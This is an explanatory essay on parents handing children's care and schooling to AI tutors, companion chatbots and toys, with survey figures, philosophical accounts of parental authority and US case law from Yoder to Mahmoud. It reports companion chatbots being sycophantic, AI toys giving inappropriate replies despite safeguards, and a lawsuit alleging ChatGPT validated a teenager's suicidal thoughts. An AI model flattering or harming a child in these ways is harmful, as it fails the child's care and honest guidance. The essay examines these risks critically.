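# Parents who delegate children's upbringing and education to AI, and the child's right to an open future

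## What parents hand over to AI, and four example cases

Parents delegate upbringing when they hand over a task of care, teaching or supervision to someone or something else while keeping responsibility for it. Grandparents, nannies and schools have long taken on such tasks. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, parents have also been able to delegate them to software that can hold a conversation. This software includes AI tutors, which teach or coach a pupil and adapt to the pupil's answers, and companion chatbots, which companies design to sustain a personal relationship with a user over many sessions. Some toys can now hold conversations too. In AI-first schools, software gives the academic instruction, and adults supervise and motivate the pupils.

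Parents make these choices under their parental authority, the moral and legal power to make decisions for their child that others must respect. The child does not consent and may live with the results for decades. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults must not close off choices the child will be entitled to make once grown. How far that right, the law and the child's present interests limit parents who bring AI into the home depends a good deal on what they do with it.

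### Four things a parent can do with AI

In the plain sense, a parent delegates by handing a task to software, such as teaching fractions, keeping a child company or minding the child for an hour while the parent does something else.

Permitting a child's own use of AI is a looser arrangement. The child chooses the tool for their own reasons, and the parent agrees, sets conditions or never objects. Much of the children's AI use counted in surveys is of this kind, and some of it happens without the parent's knowledge.

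A parent can also use AI to monitor a child. Parental controls can give the parent information about the child's conversations, such as an alert when one turns to self-harm. This differs from handing over supervision because the parent still decides how to respond.

Lastly, a parent can set the values an AI will convey, by choosing a product with a particular outlook or by writing instructions for a general one. A parent who buys an AI maths tutor delegates a task, but one who also tells it what to answer when the child asks about God is using it to pass on values, and the child may have no way of noticing.

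Parents, companies, the state and the child each control part of how AI is used in a child's upbringing. The parent decides whether to buy a product, what to permit and which of the available settings to use. The company trains the model and decides how it speaks, what it stores and which settings parents see. The state decides what companies may sell to minors, what schooling a child must have and when officials may override a parent. Australia, for example, brought codes restricting harmful material on AI services into effect on 9 March 2026. The child's control grows with age, from putting down a toy at four to secretly opening a second account at fourteen. Schools also have some control. In a spring 2026 survey, 44% of American children reported using AI on a school computer or tablet, where a parent's settings may not apply.

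### What a language model is and who configures it

Nearly all of the new products run on a language model, a program trained to predict the next word or word fragment from the text so far. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the program to improve these predictions. To produce an answer, the program predicts one word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Companies also train the model on example conversations and people's ratings of its replies, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Nobody writes the replies in advance, so neither the company nor the parent has a list of what a child will hear.

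A company steers a finished model in several ways. System instructions are text that the company places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, such as "You are a patient tutor for a nine-year-old. Give a hint before you give an answer." Some products let customers, including parents, add their own instructions. Age settings apply stricter rules to younger users, but they depend on the product knowing the user's age. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, notes that 13 is often the legal age for using these models without supervision. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, examined four companion services and found that they relied mainly on the age users gave at sign-up. Products with memory store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the text the model works from, which a child may experience as a friend remembering them.

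Neugnot-Cerioli consulted product teams and child-development experts, who named other settings that matter for teenagers, including how human the character seems, how readily it gives approval, how often it reminds the user that it is a machine, and when it refuses. Parents typically control few of these.

Instructions and filters make some replies more likely and others less likely, but they sometimes fail. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, tested three AI toys made for children and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate, despite the makers' safeguards. Some of the testers' questions were likely to draw inappropriate replies, so 27% is not the rate a family would see in ordinary play. Still, the result is evidence that choosing a "child-safe" product does not fully determine what the child hears.

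In AI research, a principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI system has the job of following. A chatbot on a child's tablet may have several principals, such as the company that provides it, the parent who set up the account and the child who is typing. An AI system is intent-aligned with a principal if it tries to do what that principal wants, where "tries" describes the system's behavior and implies no inner life. A tutor that faithfully carries out a mother's instructions is therefore intent-aligned with the mother, whether or not her instructions are good ones or good for her son.

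Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of truth or good advice. Training on people's ratings can encourage it, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Companion products are especially prone to it, and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes their characters as "highly affirming and sycophantic". Neugnot-Cerioli worries that a character that always approves will not give teenagers the disagreement and embarrassment from which they partly learn social judgement. Following a user's wishes closely can therefore serve the user badly, especially when the user is a child.

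### How common these uses are

Many children use AI themselves, though the highest figures include use they did not choose. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. It asked "How often, if ever, do you use or interact with any type of AI?" Eighty-six percent did so at least occasionally and 24% daily. The definition shown to the children included AI summaries in search results, which 75% had seen. Narrower questions give a better idea of deliberate use. Sixty-seven percent had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12, and 38% had used an AI learning tool.

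Ofcom, the British media regulator, reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 use AI, as do 66% of those aged 16 and 17. Its announcement gives neither a sample size nor fieldwork dates. In Australia, Herbert, Lister and colleagues surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 for eSafety between 2 February and 4 March 2026, and reported the results in *Talking to machines* (2026). They distinguished AI assistants, marketed mainly as tools for tasks, from AI companions, marketed as sources of friendship, romance or emotional support. They found that 78% of the children had used an assistant and 8% had used a companion such as Character.AI.

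That 8% is far below a figure campaigners often repeat. Branch, in *AI Toys Pose Danger to Children This Holiday Season*, cites an earlier Common Sense Media finding that nearly three in four American teenagers have used AI companions. Age does not explain the gap, since only 10% of Australian teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used one. The countries differ, but different definitions probably explain most of the gap. Herbert and colleagues sorted products by how companies marketed them, which is a poor guide to how children use them. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for a personal or social purpose, such as getting advice about their health or simply chatting.

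Wording also affects survey results on the question that worries parents most, whether children turn to AI for emotional support. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents from 25 September to 9 October 2025. *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* (Jungco, 2026) gives Pew's figure for emotional support as 12%. The table compares it with the nearest equivalents from other surveys. The last column is recalculated for surveys that published only a share of users.

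| Source | Children | What they had done | Published share | Share of all children surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungco, on Pew's survey | US, 13–17 | Used AI for emotional support | 12% of teenagers | 12% |
| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | Used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | 11% of children | 11% |
| Herbert and colleagues | Australia, 10–17 | Chatted about feelings or challenges | 22% of users | about 17% |
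| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | Discussed feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users | about 32% |

The Common Sense Media figure is unusually high because it includes children who do this less than once a month. Those who do it at least weekly make up 13% of AI users, or about 11% of all the children. Roughly one child in ten in these countries probably uses AI regularly for emotional company or support, and perhaps two or three times as many have tried it.

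Parents know about only part of this use. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of parents in Pew's survey said yes when asked, "As far as you know, does your teen ever use AI chatbots?" About three in ten were unsure. Among the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. In the Australian survey, 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant knew about it, against 43% of parents whose child had used a companion. The true gap between children's use and parents' knowledge may be wider, because the Australian and both American surveys recruited children through their parents, and Herbert and colleagues warn that children who hide companion use from a parent may also hide it from a questionnaire.

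McClain and colleagues found that about eight in ten parents would accept a teenager using chatbots to search for information, and roughly six in ten would accept help with schoolwork. Only 18% were comfortable with emotional support or advice, the one use that a majority rejected. Three in ten parents in lower-income households would allow it, a larger share than among better-off parents. The survey did not establish why, though families with less money may find it harder to pay for other help. About four in ten parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots, so some of them permit chatbot use only by saying nothing about it.

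Evidence of parents deliberately choosing AI for a child is thinner, and the best of it concerns toys. Robb and Mann (2026), in *AI in the Toy Box*, report a Common Sense Media poll of 1,004 American parents of children aged 8 and under, conducted from 1 to 8 December 2025. It asked about AI toys or devices designed for children, excluding general voice assistants such as Alexa. Fifteen percent of parents had bought one (12% of parents of children aged 4 and under, and 19% of parents of children aged 5 to 8). Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, adds that another 10% "definitely" planned to buy one. The headline figure of 49% includes parents who were only considering a purchase, so it measures curiosity as much as delegation. Only 19% wanted such a toy to be a companion for the child, and 56% did not. Among parents whose children already used AI toys every day, the share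 with at least some interest in companionship was higher, at 48%. A single poll cannot show whether parents who want a companion for their child buy these toys or come round to the idea after watching the child play.

Surveys of AI use for teaching don't separate use that parents chose from use that children or schools chose. In a Common Sense Media poll of 1,578 parents, reported in THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% said their child aged 8 or under had used AI for school-related learning. That might mean a tutor the parent paid for or an app the teacher assigned.

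### Four example cases

The cases below are invented, but each resembles products or practices that already exist. They differ in the child's age, who made the choice, and what the child can know about it.

**Case A.** The parents of a four-year-old girl buy a plush toy with a language model inside, mainly to keep her company while they work. The task they hand over is companionship. Toys like those Klein describes may tell a child that they love her, bring up past conversations and ask about her day. The girl did not ask for the toy and may not understand that it is not alive. Common Sense Media recommends no AI toys for children aged 5 or under, but her parents believe the toy will help her talk.

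**Case B.** A nine-year-old boy gets most of his lessons from an AI tutor. It sets his work in reading, mathematics and science, marks it and decides what comes next. An adult in the room encourages him and keeps order but doesn't teach the subjects. His parents chose the arrangement because he was bored in an ordinary classroom. Most children in the surveys rely on AI far less. Even among American teenagers, only one in ten does all or most schoolwork with a chatbot's help, according to Pew findings reported in CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*. Those teenagers generally still have teachers.

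**Case C.** A fourteen-year-old girl talks most evenings to a companion chatbot, a character she designed herself. Her parents allowed it on condition that the company alert them if a conversation suggests danger. They do not see the conversations. She knows that alerts exist but not what triggers them. Her parents already know more than most, given how few Australian parents knew of a child's companion use. They fear a case like that of a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, as *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) recounts. It is uncertain how well the alerts would protect the girl. The paper reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found that researchers had proposed many safeguards but built few and tested even fewer.

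**Case D.** Parents have set up an AI tutor to teach one religious or political creed as true and to avoid rival views. They have instructed it to answer questions about other beliefs briefly and then return to the lesson. The tutor is patient, teaches arithmetic well and does as the parents ask, so it is intent-aligned with them. The child cannot see the instructions, so they can't easily tell whether a short answer means there is little to say or the tutor was told to be brief. The case leaves the child's age open because the same instructions have different implications for a six-year-old than for a sixteen-year-old who has begun to doubt the creed. The survey figures above don't show how many parents do this, but a chatbot that accepts written instructions is all they need.

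## Where parental authority comes from and whether it can be delegated

The parents in all four cases rely on parental authority. How much of it they can delegate to software depends on why they have it, and philosophers and legal scholars disagree about that.

### Four accounts of parental authority

The English philosopher John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that parents' power over their children comes from their duty to care for them until the children can govern themselves. So a foster father who brings up an abandoned child has as much power as a natural father, and a father who stops looking after his child loses it. Locke allowed a father to put his son's education in other hands, and wrote that an apprentice owed his master much of the obedience he had owed his parents. But a schoolmaster or craftsman could take on duties to the boy along with power over him.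 An AI toy can't owe a child anything, so on Locke's account the parents keep all of the duty, however much of the work the toy does.

Elizabeth Scott and Robert Scott, American law professors, gave this idea a modern legal form in *Parents as Fiduciaries* (1995). They compared parents to other fiduciaries, such as trustees and company directors, who hold power over other people's affairs and must use it for those people's benefit. On this view, parents have rights largely because they need discretion to do the job. The comparison is weak on enforcement, because shareholders can sue a bad director, but a four-year-old can't sue her parents or even know that they are doing the job badly. According to *Children's Rights* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if parents are trustees, someone other than the parent and the child must be able to enforce the trust. Delegation adds to the problem,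 because the child now relies on her parents to notice when the delegate does badly.

The political philosophers Brighouse and Swift (2007), in *Family Values & Social Justice*, agree that parents are fiduciaries but add that being one is good for the parent too. Children need someone to look after their physical, intellectual, moral and emotional development. Many adults have an interest in an intimate relationship with a child who depends on them and loves them spontaneously, and no relationship with another adult can replace it. So when a parent delegates nearly everything, both parent and child lose something. Brighouse and Swift later expanded the theory in their book *Family Values* (2014). According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory recognizes only a parental interest in a relationship that is good for the child. If so, parents can't justify using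 a harmful delegate by saying that it helps them enjoy being parents.

The American legal scholars James Dwyer and Samantha Godwin doubt that parents have any right of their own to control a child's life. Dwyer would leave them only a legal privilege to care for the child in ways that serve the child's interests. Godwin argues in *Against Parental Rights* (2015) that parents can meet their responsibilities without the broad rights they now have in law. *Political Parenthood* argues that nobody can have a personal moral right to as much power over another person as parents have over a child, so a parent's authority must come from the community, whose norms assign each child to particular adults. On this view, parents can still hire a nanny, but the community has a say in which delegates are acceptable. American courts, by contrast, treat parents' control of upbringing as a limited constitutional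 right.

### The bedtime-story argument

Brighouse and Swift were not writing about delegation. They wanted to know how a society that believes in equal opportunity can let parents favour their own children. They listed ways in which better-off parents pass on advantages, from bequests and private tuition to bedtime stories, and argued that family values justify protecting only those that a close relationship needs. Bedtime stories pass this test. Brighouse and Swift, in *Legitimate Parental Partiality*, give elite private schooling as an example that fails it. Their reasoning also supports an argument about which tasks parents can hand over:

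1. Parents have authority so that they can serve the child's interests and keep up a close relationship with the child.
2. Some tasks serve these ends only through their result. A vaccination protects a child whoever drives her to the clinic.
3. Other tasks also matter because the parent and child do them together, and their relationship consists partly of such occasions.
4. A delegate can produce the result of such a task but can't turn it into time spent with the parent.
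5. So any competent delegate will do where only the result matters, but handing over a shared occasion costs the parent and child something even if the delegate performs perfectly.

Bedtime reading shows why the third premise is plausible. A father reading to his daughter sits close to her, gives her his full attention at an important time of day, calms her, and shares a story they can talk about later. A chatbot could read the same words with more expression but would provide almost none of this.

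It is harder to say how much the father may delegate. Brighouse and Swift ask for "ample space" for such activities, so playing a recorded story on some nights is consistent with their argument and presumably doesn't harm the child. The Notre Dame review also finds the book ambiguous, because it sometimes describes protected activities as necessary to the relationship and sometimes only as weightier than others. If bedtime reading is necessary, a mother who gives it up to work nights does wrong. If it is only weightier, she can balance it against her wages and find other times to be with her child. The weaker claim is more believable, since parents who can't read also have close relationships with their children.

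Of the tasks parents might hand over, teaching arithmetic comes closest to mattering only for its result. A child can learn fractions from software, which may explain them better than her parents could. Delegating this can still involve a small loss, because Brighouse and Swift count sharing one's enthusiasms among the protected activities, so a mother who loves mathematics has a reason to teach some of it herself. Reading aloud matters more evenly for its result and for the relationship between parent and child. Software that reads to a child in the afternoon can build her vocabulary, while a parent who reads to her at bedtime also strengthens their relationship.

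Discipline is difficult to delegate for reasons that have little to do with intimacy. A device can enforce a simple limit, such as turning off a game at seven o'clock, but it is much less able to judge whether a child is being naughty, careless or merely curious. Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, imagine a robot that takes doughnuts from a child to keep her from becoming obese. The robot uses force for the child's own good, but she needs a person who can explain the rule, hear her objection and change the rule if it is a bad one.

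Of these tasks, comforting is the one where it is hardest to say whether parents can delegate it. Nannies and nursery staff comfort children every day, and a crying child shouldn't have to wait until her mother finishes work. But comforting a child depends on knowing why she is upset. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that a child crying over a lost toy needs a different response from one who has been abused. When parents comfort a child, she also learns that she can go to them.

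Software can help a parent comfort a child without taking the parent's place. *PACEE* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that coaches parents of children aged 3 to 6 through conversations about feelings. All five parents interviewed during its design wanted to keep the main role themselves. In a test with 16 families, the researchers found that conversations were more meaningful and discussed emotions more deeply than when parents used an ordinary chatbot for help. The test was small and can't show whether the children benefited later. The assistant also gives parents ready-made sentences to say, so parents who rely on it heavily may still be delegating part of the comforting.

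### Conditions for handing a task over

Trust law has rules for delegating power held for someone else's benefit. Under the Uniform Prudent Investor Act (1994), a model law that most American states have adopted, a trustee may leave investment decisions to an agent but must choose the agent with care, set the terms and review the work periodically. The agent owes the trust reasonable care. Parents need similar rules. The delegate should be competent at the task, someone should be accountable for failures, and the parents should be able to check on the delegate and take the task back.

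A good nanny can meet all of these conditions. The parents can call families she has worked for, watch her with the child and notice if the child dreads her arrival. She is accountable to the parents and under criminal law, and the parents can dismiss her, although the child may miss her badly.

Parents who choose a boarding school can see much less of their child's daily life, and they depend on school reports and on the child being old enough to phone home. Inspection and the staff's legal duties partly make up for this. Parents can withdraw a child mid-year, but they may lose fees and she may lose friends. A school could meet every condition and still take away most of the evenings on which the bedtime-story argument depends, so parents have to consider that loss separately.

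The toy in case A, which keeps a four-year-old company while her parents work, meets the conditions less well. Common Sense Media's tests showed that the safeguards on such toys sometimes fail. The girl's parents may overhear some conversations, but she can't reliably report what the toy told her yesterday. The toy also can't be held responsible for anything. Sharkey and Sharkey compare blaming a robot for harm to holding a knife responsible for a murder, and they describe a long chain of people who might be responsible instead, including the parents, the manufacturer and the programmers. The parents can at least switch the toy off. They would come much closer to meeting the conditions if they gave it a smaller task, such as a half-hour word game while one of them cooks in the same room.

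### The robot-nanny debate

In 2010 Noel and Amanda Sharkey, of the University of Sheffield, published an argument against robot nannies. They expected robots to become good at preventing accidents, which would let parents stay away for much longer than television does. They also expected children to readily treat the robots as friends. In one study they cite, toddlers who spent five months with a humanoid robot in day care hugged it, looked after it and bonded with it more than with a teddy bear. But a robot could respond to a cry without understanding its cause, and the Sharkeys concluded that a child who spent most of her time with one would lack the sensitive care that secure attachment requires. They were wary of giving robots even routine jobs such as bathing and changing, since these help to build the bond between child and carer. This makes it less clear that bathing matters only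 for its result.

The Sharkeys had no direct evidence that robot care causes long-term harm, because an experiment that left children with robots for years would be unethical. They relied instead on studies of neglected children in Romanian orphanages and of baby monkeys that grew up with cloth dummies for mothers. These studies are a reason to fear near-total robot care, but we can infer little from them about an hour a day, and the Sharkeys accepted that a couple of hours might be no worse than television. In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010), they explain that they chose the extreme case on purpose, as engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began.

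The Sharkeys' legal argument is stronger. An English court convicted two parents of neglect for leaving a 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, although the child was not physically harmed. The Sharkeys thought negligence would be difficult to prove against parents who had a monitoring robot and could be home within minutes. Better protection against accidents could therefore make emotional neglect harder to prosecute.

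Interaction Studies (2010) published the Sharkeys' article with replies from other researchers. Most agreed that exclusive care by robots was a bad idea, and the disagreement was mainly about part-time care. In *Strange Carers*, Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt compared the parent to a doctor and the robot to a nurse. The parent would set the plan of care, and the robot would carry out instructions, use some discretion and hand back control according to a clear protocol. All three expected the child's later development to depend mainly on the quality of the human care. The Sharkeys summarise a reply by Zoll and Spielhagen, who thought even short periods of robot care could affect how children form attachments and argued that makers should have to show that robots benefit children before anyone uses them. This would be a much stricter requirement than showing no harm.

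Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, expected fear of liability to make companies undersell their robots as toys or monitors. She expected parents to treat the robots much like television, using them to supplement human care without replacing it. But she worried that some children might come to prefer machines because machines are more predictable than people. Whitby, another respondent, thought robot nannies would arrive gradually, as well-meaning parents who worked long hours left children with them for longer and longer. The Sharkeys accepted that this was more likely than companies openly advertising robot nannies.

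The Common Sense Media toy poll partly supports both Bryson and Whitby. Few parents wanted a companion for their child, which fits Bryson's view, but interest was higher among parents whose children already used AI toys every day, which fits Whitby's. Bryson also expected parents to be liable, but families, including the parents who sued OpenAI, now dispute this in court, at least for chatbots.

The technology has changed more clearly. One of the most advanced robots the Sharkeys reviewed got out of difficult conversations by joking or dancing. Petters and colleagues thought the skills a good carer uses with an exploring child, such as giving explanations and refining the child's own, were almost impossibly abstract for a robot. Language models can now do both passably. But a plush toy without a camera still can't detect that a child is about to climb a bookcase, and it can't take account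 of her having slept badly unless someone tells it.

### "Parents have always delegated"

Parents have used wet nurses, tutors, apprenticeships and television, and few people think all those parents did wrong. This history is a good reply to anyone who objects to delegation as such, but it doesn't show that every new delegate meets the conditions a good nanny meets. AI products differ from older delegates in at least three ways that might matter.

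A company can change an AI product remotely. A toy that gets its replies from a company's servers can start behaving differently overnight while looking exactly the same. People change too, and a nursery can replace its staff, but parents usually meet the new carer. The company can also withdraw the product. In December 2024 the American firm Embodied told families that it was closing and that Moxie, its robot for children, would probably stop working because it relied on the firm's servers. This difference from human carers applies to most products that use a large language model online, but hardly to a toy that runs a fixed program offline. Makers could reduce it by announcing changes and letting parents refuse them.

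Commercial interest is less distinctive of AI, since nannies work for money, private schools charge fees and television companies have long sold children's attention to advertisers. The important difference is in how the delegate earns more. A nanny's wages don't usually rise because a child can't bear to be parted from her, but a company that sells a monthly subscription gains when a child won't give up the product. A company that sells a toy once has less reason to encourage that attachment, though it may still exaggerate what the toy can do. The Sharkeys quote a website that called a Hello Kitty robot perfect for people without much time to stay with their child, but one of their critics, Movellan, replied that an independent marketing firm had made the claim.

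Finally, one system can serve millions of children. Textbooks and television programmes also reached millions, but every family got the same content and could discuss it. A chatbot gives each child different replies, so parents can't easily compare them, and a flaw in the underlying model's behaviour may appear in many homes before anyone sees the pattern. Today this applies more to general chatbots than to individual toys, which have far fewer users. Scale also has an advantage over hiring nannies, because a regulator or consumer group can test one model of toy for every family that owns it, provided the maker doesn't change the software afterwards.

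## Wisconsin v. Yoder and the constitutional limits on parents' control of education

American courts protect parental authority through two clauses of the Constitution, neither of which mentions parents. The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving people of liberty without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held since the 1920s that this liberty includes raising one's children. The Free Exercise Clause of the First Amendment protects the practice of religion, which for many parents includes teaching their faith to their children.

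A parent's chance of winning under either clause depends largely on how closely the court examines the law. Under rational-basis review, the most lenient test, a law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, and the government nearly always wins. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and many laws fail. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the leading case on schooling, the U.S. Supreme Court examined a school-attendance law closely and excused Amish parents from it. Parents who want software to teach their children would have to rely on that case and a handful of others.

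### Meyer, Pierce and Prince

After the First World War, Nebraska banned schools from teaching modern foreign languages to children who had not finished the eighth grade. The state convicted Robert Meyer of teaching a ten-year-old boy to read German at a Lutheran school. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), holding that the Fourteenth Amendment protected both Meyer's right to teach and the parents' right to engage him. Parents' constitutional right to control their children's education therefore included, from the beginning, the right to choose someone else to teach them.

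In 1922 Oregon required nearly all children between 8 and 16 to attend public schools. A Catholic order and a military academy sued, and in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925) the Supreme Court blocked the law because it unreasonably interfered with parents' liberty to direct their children's education. The Court said states have no general power to "standardize" their children. The ruling let parents choose among schools but left the state to decide what counted as a school. The Court noted that nobody in the case questioned the state's power to inspect schools, make every child attend one, and require teachers of good character and studies essential to citizenship.

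*Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944) limited even religious parents' authority over their children. Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness, was the guardian of her nine-year-old niece and took her to distribute religious magazines on the street. Massachusetts convicted Prince under its child labour laws. The Court upheld the conviction, although Prince had stayed nearby and both she and the girl regarded the work as a religious duty. It held that a state has more power over children's activities than over the same activities by adults.

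### The reasoning in Yoder

Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, three fathers from Amish churches, kept their children out of school after the eighth grade. Two of the children were 15 and one was 14. The fathers' lawyer proposed Pennsylvania's compromise, in which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school and otherwise worked on the farm and in the house. The state superintendent refused because this would not be "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling. A county court convicted the fathers and fined them $5 each.

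Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, began by recognizing that Wisconsin could impose reasonable rules on basic education. But the state could outweigh a legitimate religious claim only with an interest of the highest order that it could not serve in some other way.

Burger then asked whether the claim was religious. He wrote that people can't use a way of life to escape reasonable regulation of education if their reasons are purely secular. If the Amish had rejected modern values as Henry David Thoreau did when he withdrew to Walden Pond, their choice would have been "philosophical and personal rather than religious", and the First Amendment's religion clauses would not have protected it. The Amish met this requirement because a shared faith governed their daily lives in detail, and Wisconsin accepted that they were sincere.

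The Court then considered the burden on the Amish. High school would expose the children to competition, worldly ambition and peer pressure at the age when Amish teenagers learn farm work and prepare for adult baptism. John Hostetler, an expert on Amish society, testified that compulsory high school could cause the children great psychological harm and would eventually destroy the Amish community. Wisconsin did not dispute the evidence. Burger found that the law threatened the community's survival and did not think it mattered that Wisconsin applied it to everyone.

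Wisconsin argued that schooling prepares people to be citizens and to support themselves. Burger accepted both aims but found that one or two more years of school would add little to either. The children had already completed eight grades, and their community would continue to train them. The Amish of Green County, where the families lived, had no record of crime, unemployment or public assistance. Wisconsin also worried about children who would later leave the Amish. Burger called this speculative, since the state had no evidence that people who left became a burden on anyone.

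Wisconsin's last argument was that it could protect children from their parents' choices. An exemption might let parents take away a child's chance to choose intelligently between Amish life and the outside world. Feinberg later took up this issue when he argued for the right to an open future. Burger replied that one could say the same of every church school, and that the state would itself be shaping Amish children's religious future if it forced them to attend two more years of high school. He allowed states to override parents whose decisions endanger a child's health or safety or could place significant burdens on society.

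Burger also tried to keep the ruling narrow. He wrote that probably few other religious groups could make such a showing, and he stressed that the Amish did not claim to have recently discovered a "progressive" way of bringing up children. Justice Byron White wrote in a concurrence, which two others in the majority joined, that it would have been "a very different case" for him if the parents had refused all schooling. He found the question close, and he thought a state could legitimately try to give children an option other than the life they grew up in.

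### Justice Douglas and the children's views

Justice William Douglas agreed that Jonas Yoder should win, because Yoder's daughter Frieda had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school. He dissented in the cases of the other two fathers, because nobody had asked their children. He argued that when a court exempts parents, it imposes their idea of religious duty on the child, so it should first hear any child mature enough to disagree. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with Amish tradition, and that the decision put the child's future at risk rather than the parents'.

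Douglas thought hearing the children would be practical. Courts already listened to much younger children in custody disputes, and a 1968 survey counted only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin. He also had evidence that some of the children might disagree with their parents, since 30% of the members of one Pennsylvania church had left and other estimates were as high as 50%.

The majority answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, so the case concerned only their rights. It left open what a court should do if a child wanted to attend high school and the parents refused, and the Supreme Court has still not settled this.

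A sixteen-year-old in case D who has begun to doubt the creed is the kind of child Douglas had in mind. Douglas's proposal would do less for a six-year-old, whose view a judge would be unlikely to follow. It also depends on children knowing what their parents have chosen. In case D, a judge would have to explain the tutor's hidden instructions before asking for the child's opinion.

### From Mozert to Mahmoud

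For decades after *Yoder*, religious parents who objected to particular lessons had little success. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), fundamentalist Christian parents in Tennessee wanted their children excused from a series of reading textbooks. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled against them, holding that a public school does not burden a child's religion merely by exposing the child to ideas, as long as it does not make the child affirm or deny a belief or do something the religion forbids.

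The Supreme Court later made religious exemptions generally harder to win. It held in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) that a state may usually enforce a neutral law against everyone, even if the law burdens somebody's religion. The justices distinguished *Yoder* as a case that involved both free exercise and parents' right to direct their children's education, as the Congressional Research Service's *Free Exercise of Religion at School* explains. Lawyers call such combinations hybrid rights.

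*Troxel v. Granville* (2000) concerned the parental right without a religious claim. A Washington State law let anyone ask a court for visits with a child, and a judge could grant them whenever they served the child's best interests. A judge gave two grandparents more time with their granddaughters than the girls' mother wanted, and the Supreme Court ruled for the mother. The four-justice plurality wrote that judges must give special weight to a fit parent's decision, but it did not say how strictly courts should examine laws that interfere with the parental right. Only Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied strict scrutiny.

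The U.S. Supreme Court returned to parents' control of education in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025). Montgomery County, Maryland, had added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to elementary English lessons, then stopped letting parents take their children out when teachers used those books. Muslim, Catholic and Ukrainian Orthodox parents sued. The Court held, six to three, that they were entitled to notice and opt-outs while the lawsuit continued.

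Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, took his test from *Yoder*. A school burdens parents' free exercise if its requirements "substantially interfere" with the child's religious development or pose a real threat of undermining the beliefs the parents want to pass on. Whether they do depends on the particular religion, the child's age and whether the school presents the material neutrally or presses pupils to agree. Among the replies the county suggested to teachers was telling a child that it was "hurtful" to say that someone born a girl can't be a boy. Alito rejected the distinction between exposure and compulsion on which *Mozert* had relied. He also held that the burden remained even though parents could pay for private school, teach the child at home or correct the lessons in the evening.

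The lower courts had treated *Yoder* as a ruling about the Amish, but Alito wrote that the Court had never confined it to its facts. He attributed Burger's remark that few groups could succeed to how much the Amish had asked for. Parents who want to withdraw their children from all conventional schooling must show that it would interfere with the children's religious development "substantially and systemically", and Alito accepted that groups other than the Amish might struggle to do so. Parents who object to one book or lesson have less to prove. If a law imposes the kind of burden found in *Yoder*, courts apply strict scrutiny even if the law is neutral. The majority saw no need to decide whether hybrid rights remain a separate route to strict scrutiny.

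Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that merely encountering ideas contrary to one's beliefs does not prohibit the exercise of religion, and that schools might now have to notify parents and let them opt their children out of countless ordinary lessons. Her concern about the rule's reach was reasonable, because Alito's factors leave much to individual judges.

### Rulings in 2026

The storybook case was settled in February 2026. The Baltimore Post-Examiner's *Montgomery County forced to pay religious families $1.5 million* (2026), which relays the account of the parents' lawyers, reports that the school board agreed to pay $1.5 million, notify parents of lessons on family life and human sexuality, and let them opt their children out.

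The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Mirabelli v. Bonta* on 2 March 2026 is more important for parents without a religious claim. California's policies kept schools from telling parents about a child's gender transition at school unless the child consented. The Court let an order against those policies take effect while the state appealed. It found that religious parents would probably win under *Mahmoud* and *Yoder*, and that parents with non-religious objections would probably win under the Due Process Clause because the policies shut them out of decisions about their child's mental health.

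The ruling is provisional, and the vote was apparently 6–3 (Walsh, 2026, *Supreme Court Backs Parents in School Gender Disclosure Fight*). Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court had rushed through difficult questions without oral argument. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, joined by two colleagues, replied that the due process claim needed only a straightforward application of *Meyer*, *Pierce* and a 1979 case on psychiatric care. She wrote that California's policy would probably fail "heightened scrutiny" but did not say whether she meant strict scrutiny or a less demanding standard.

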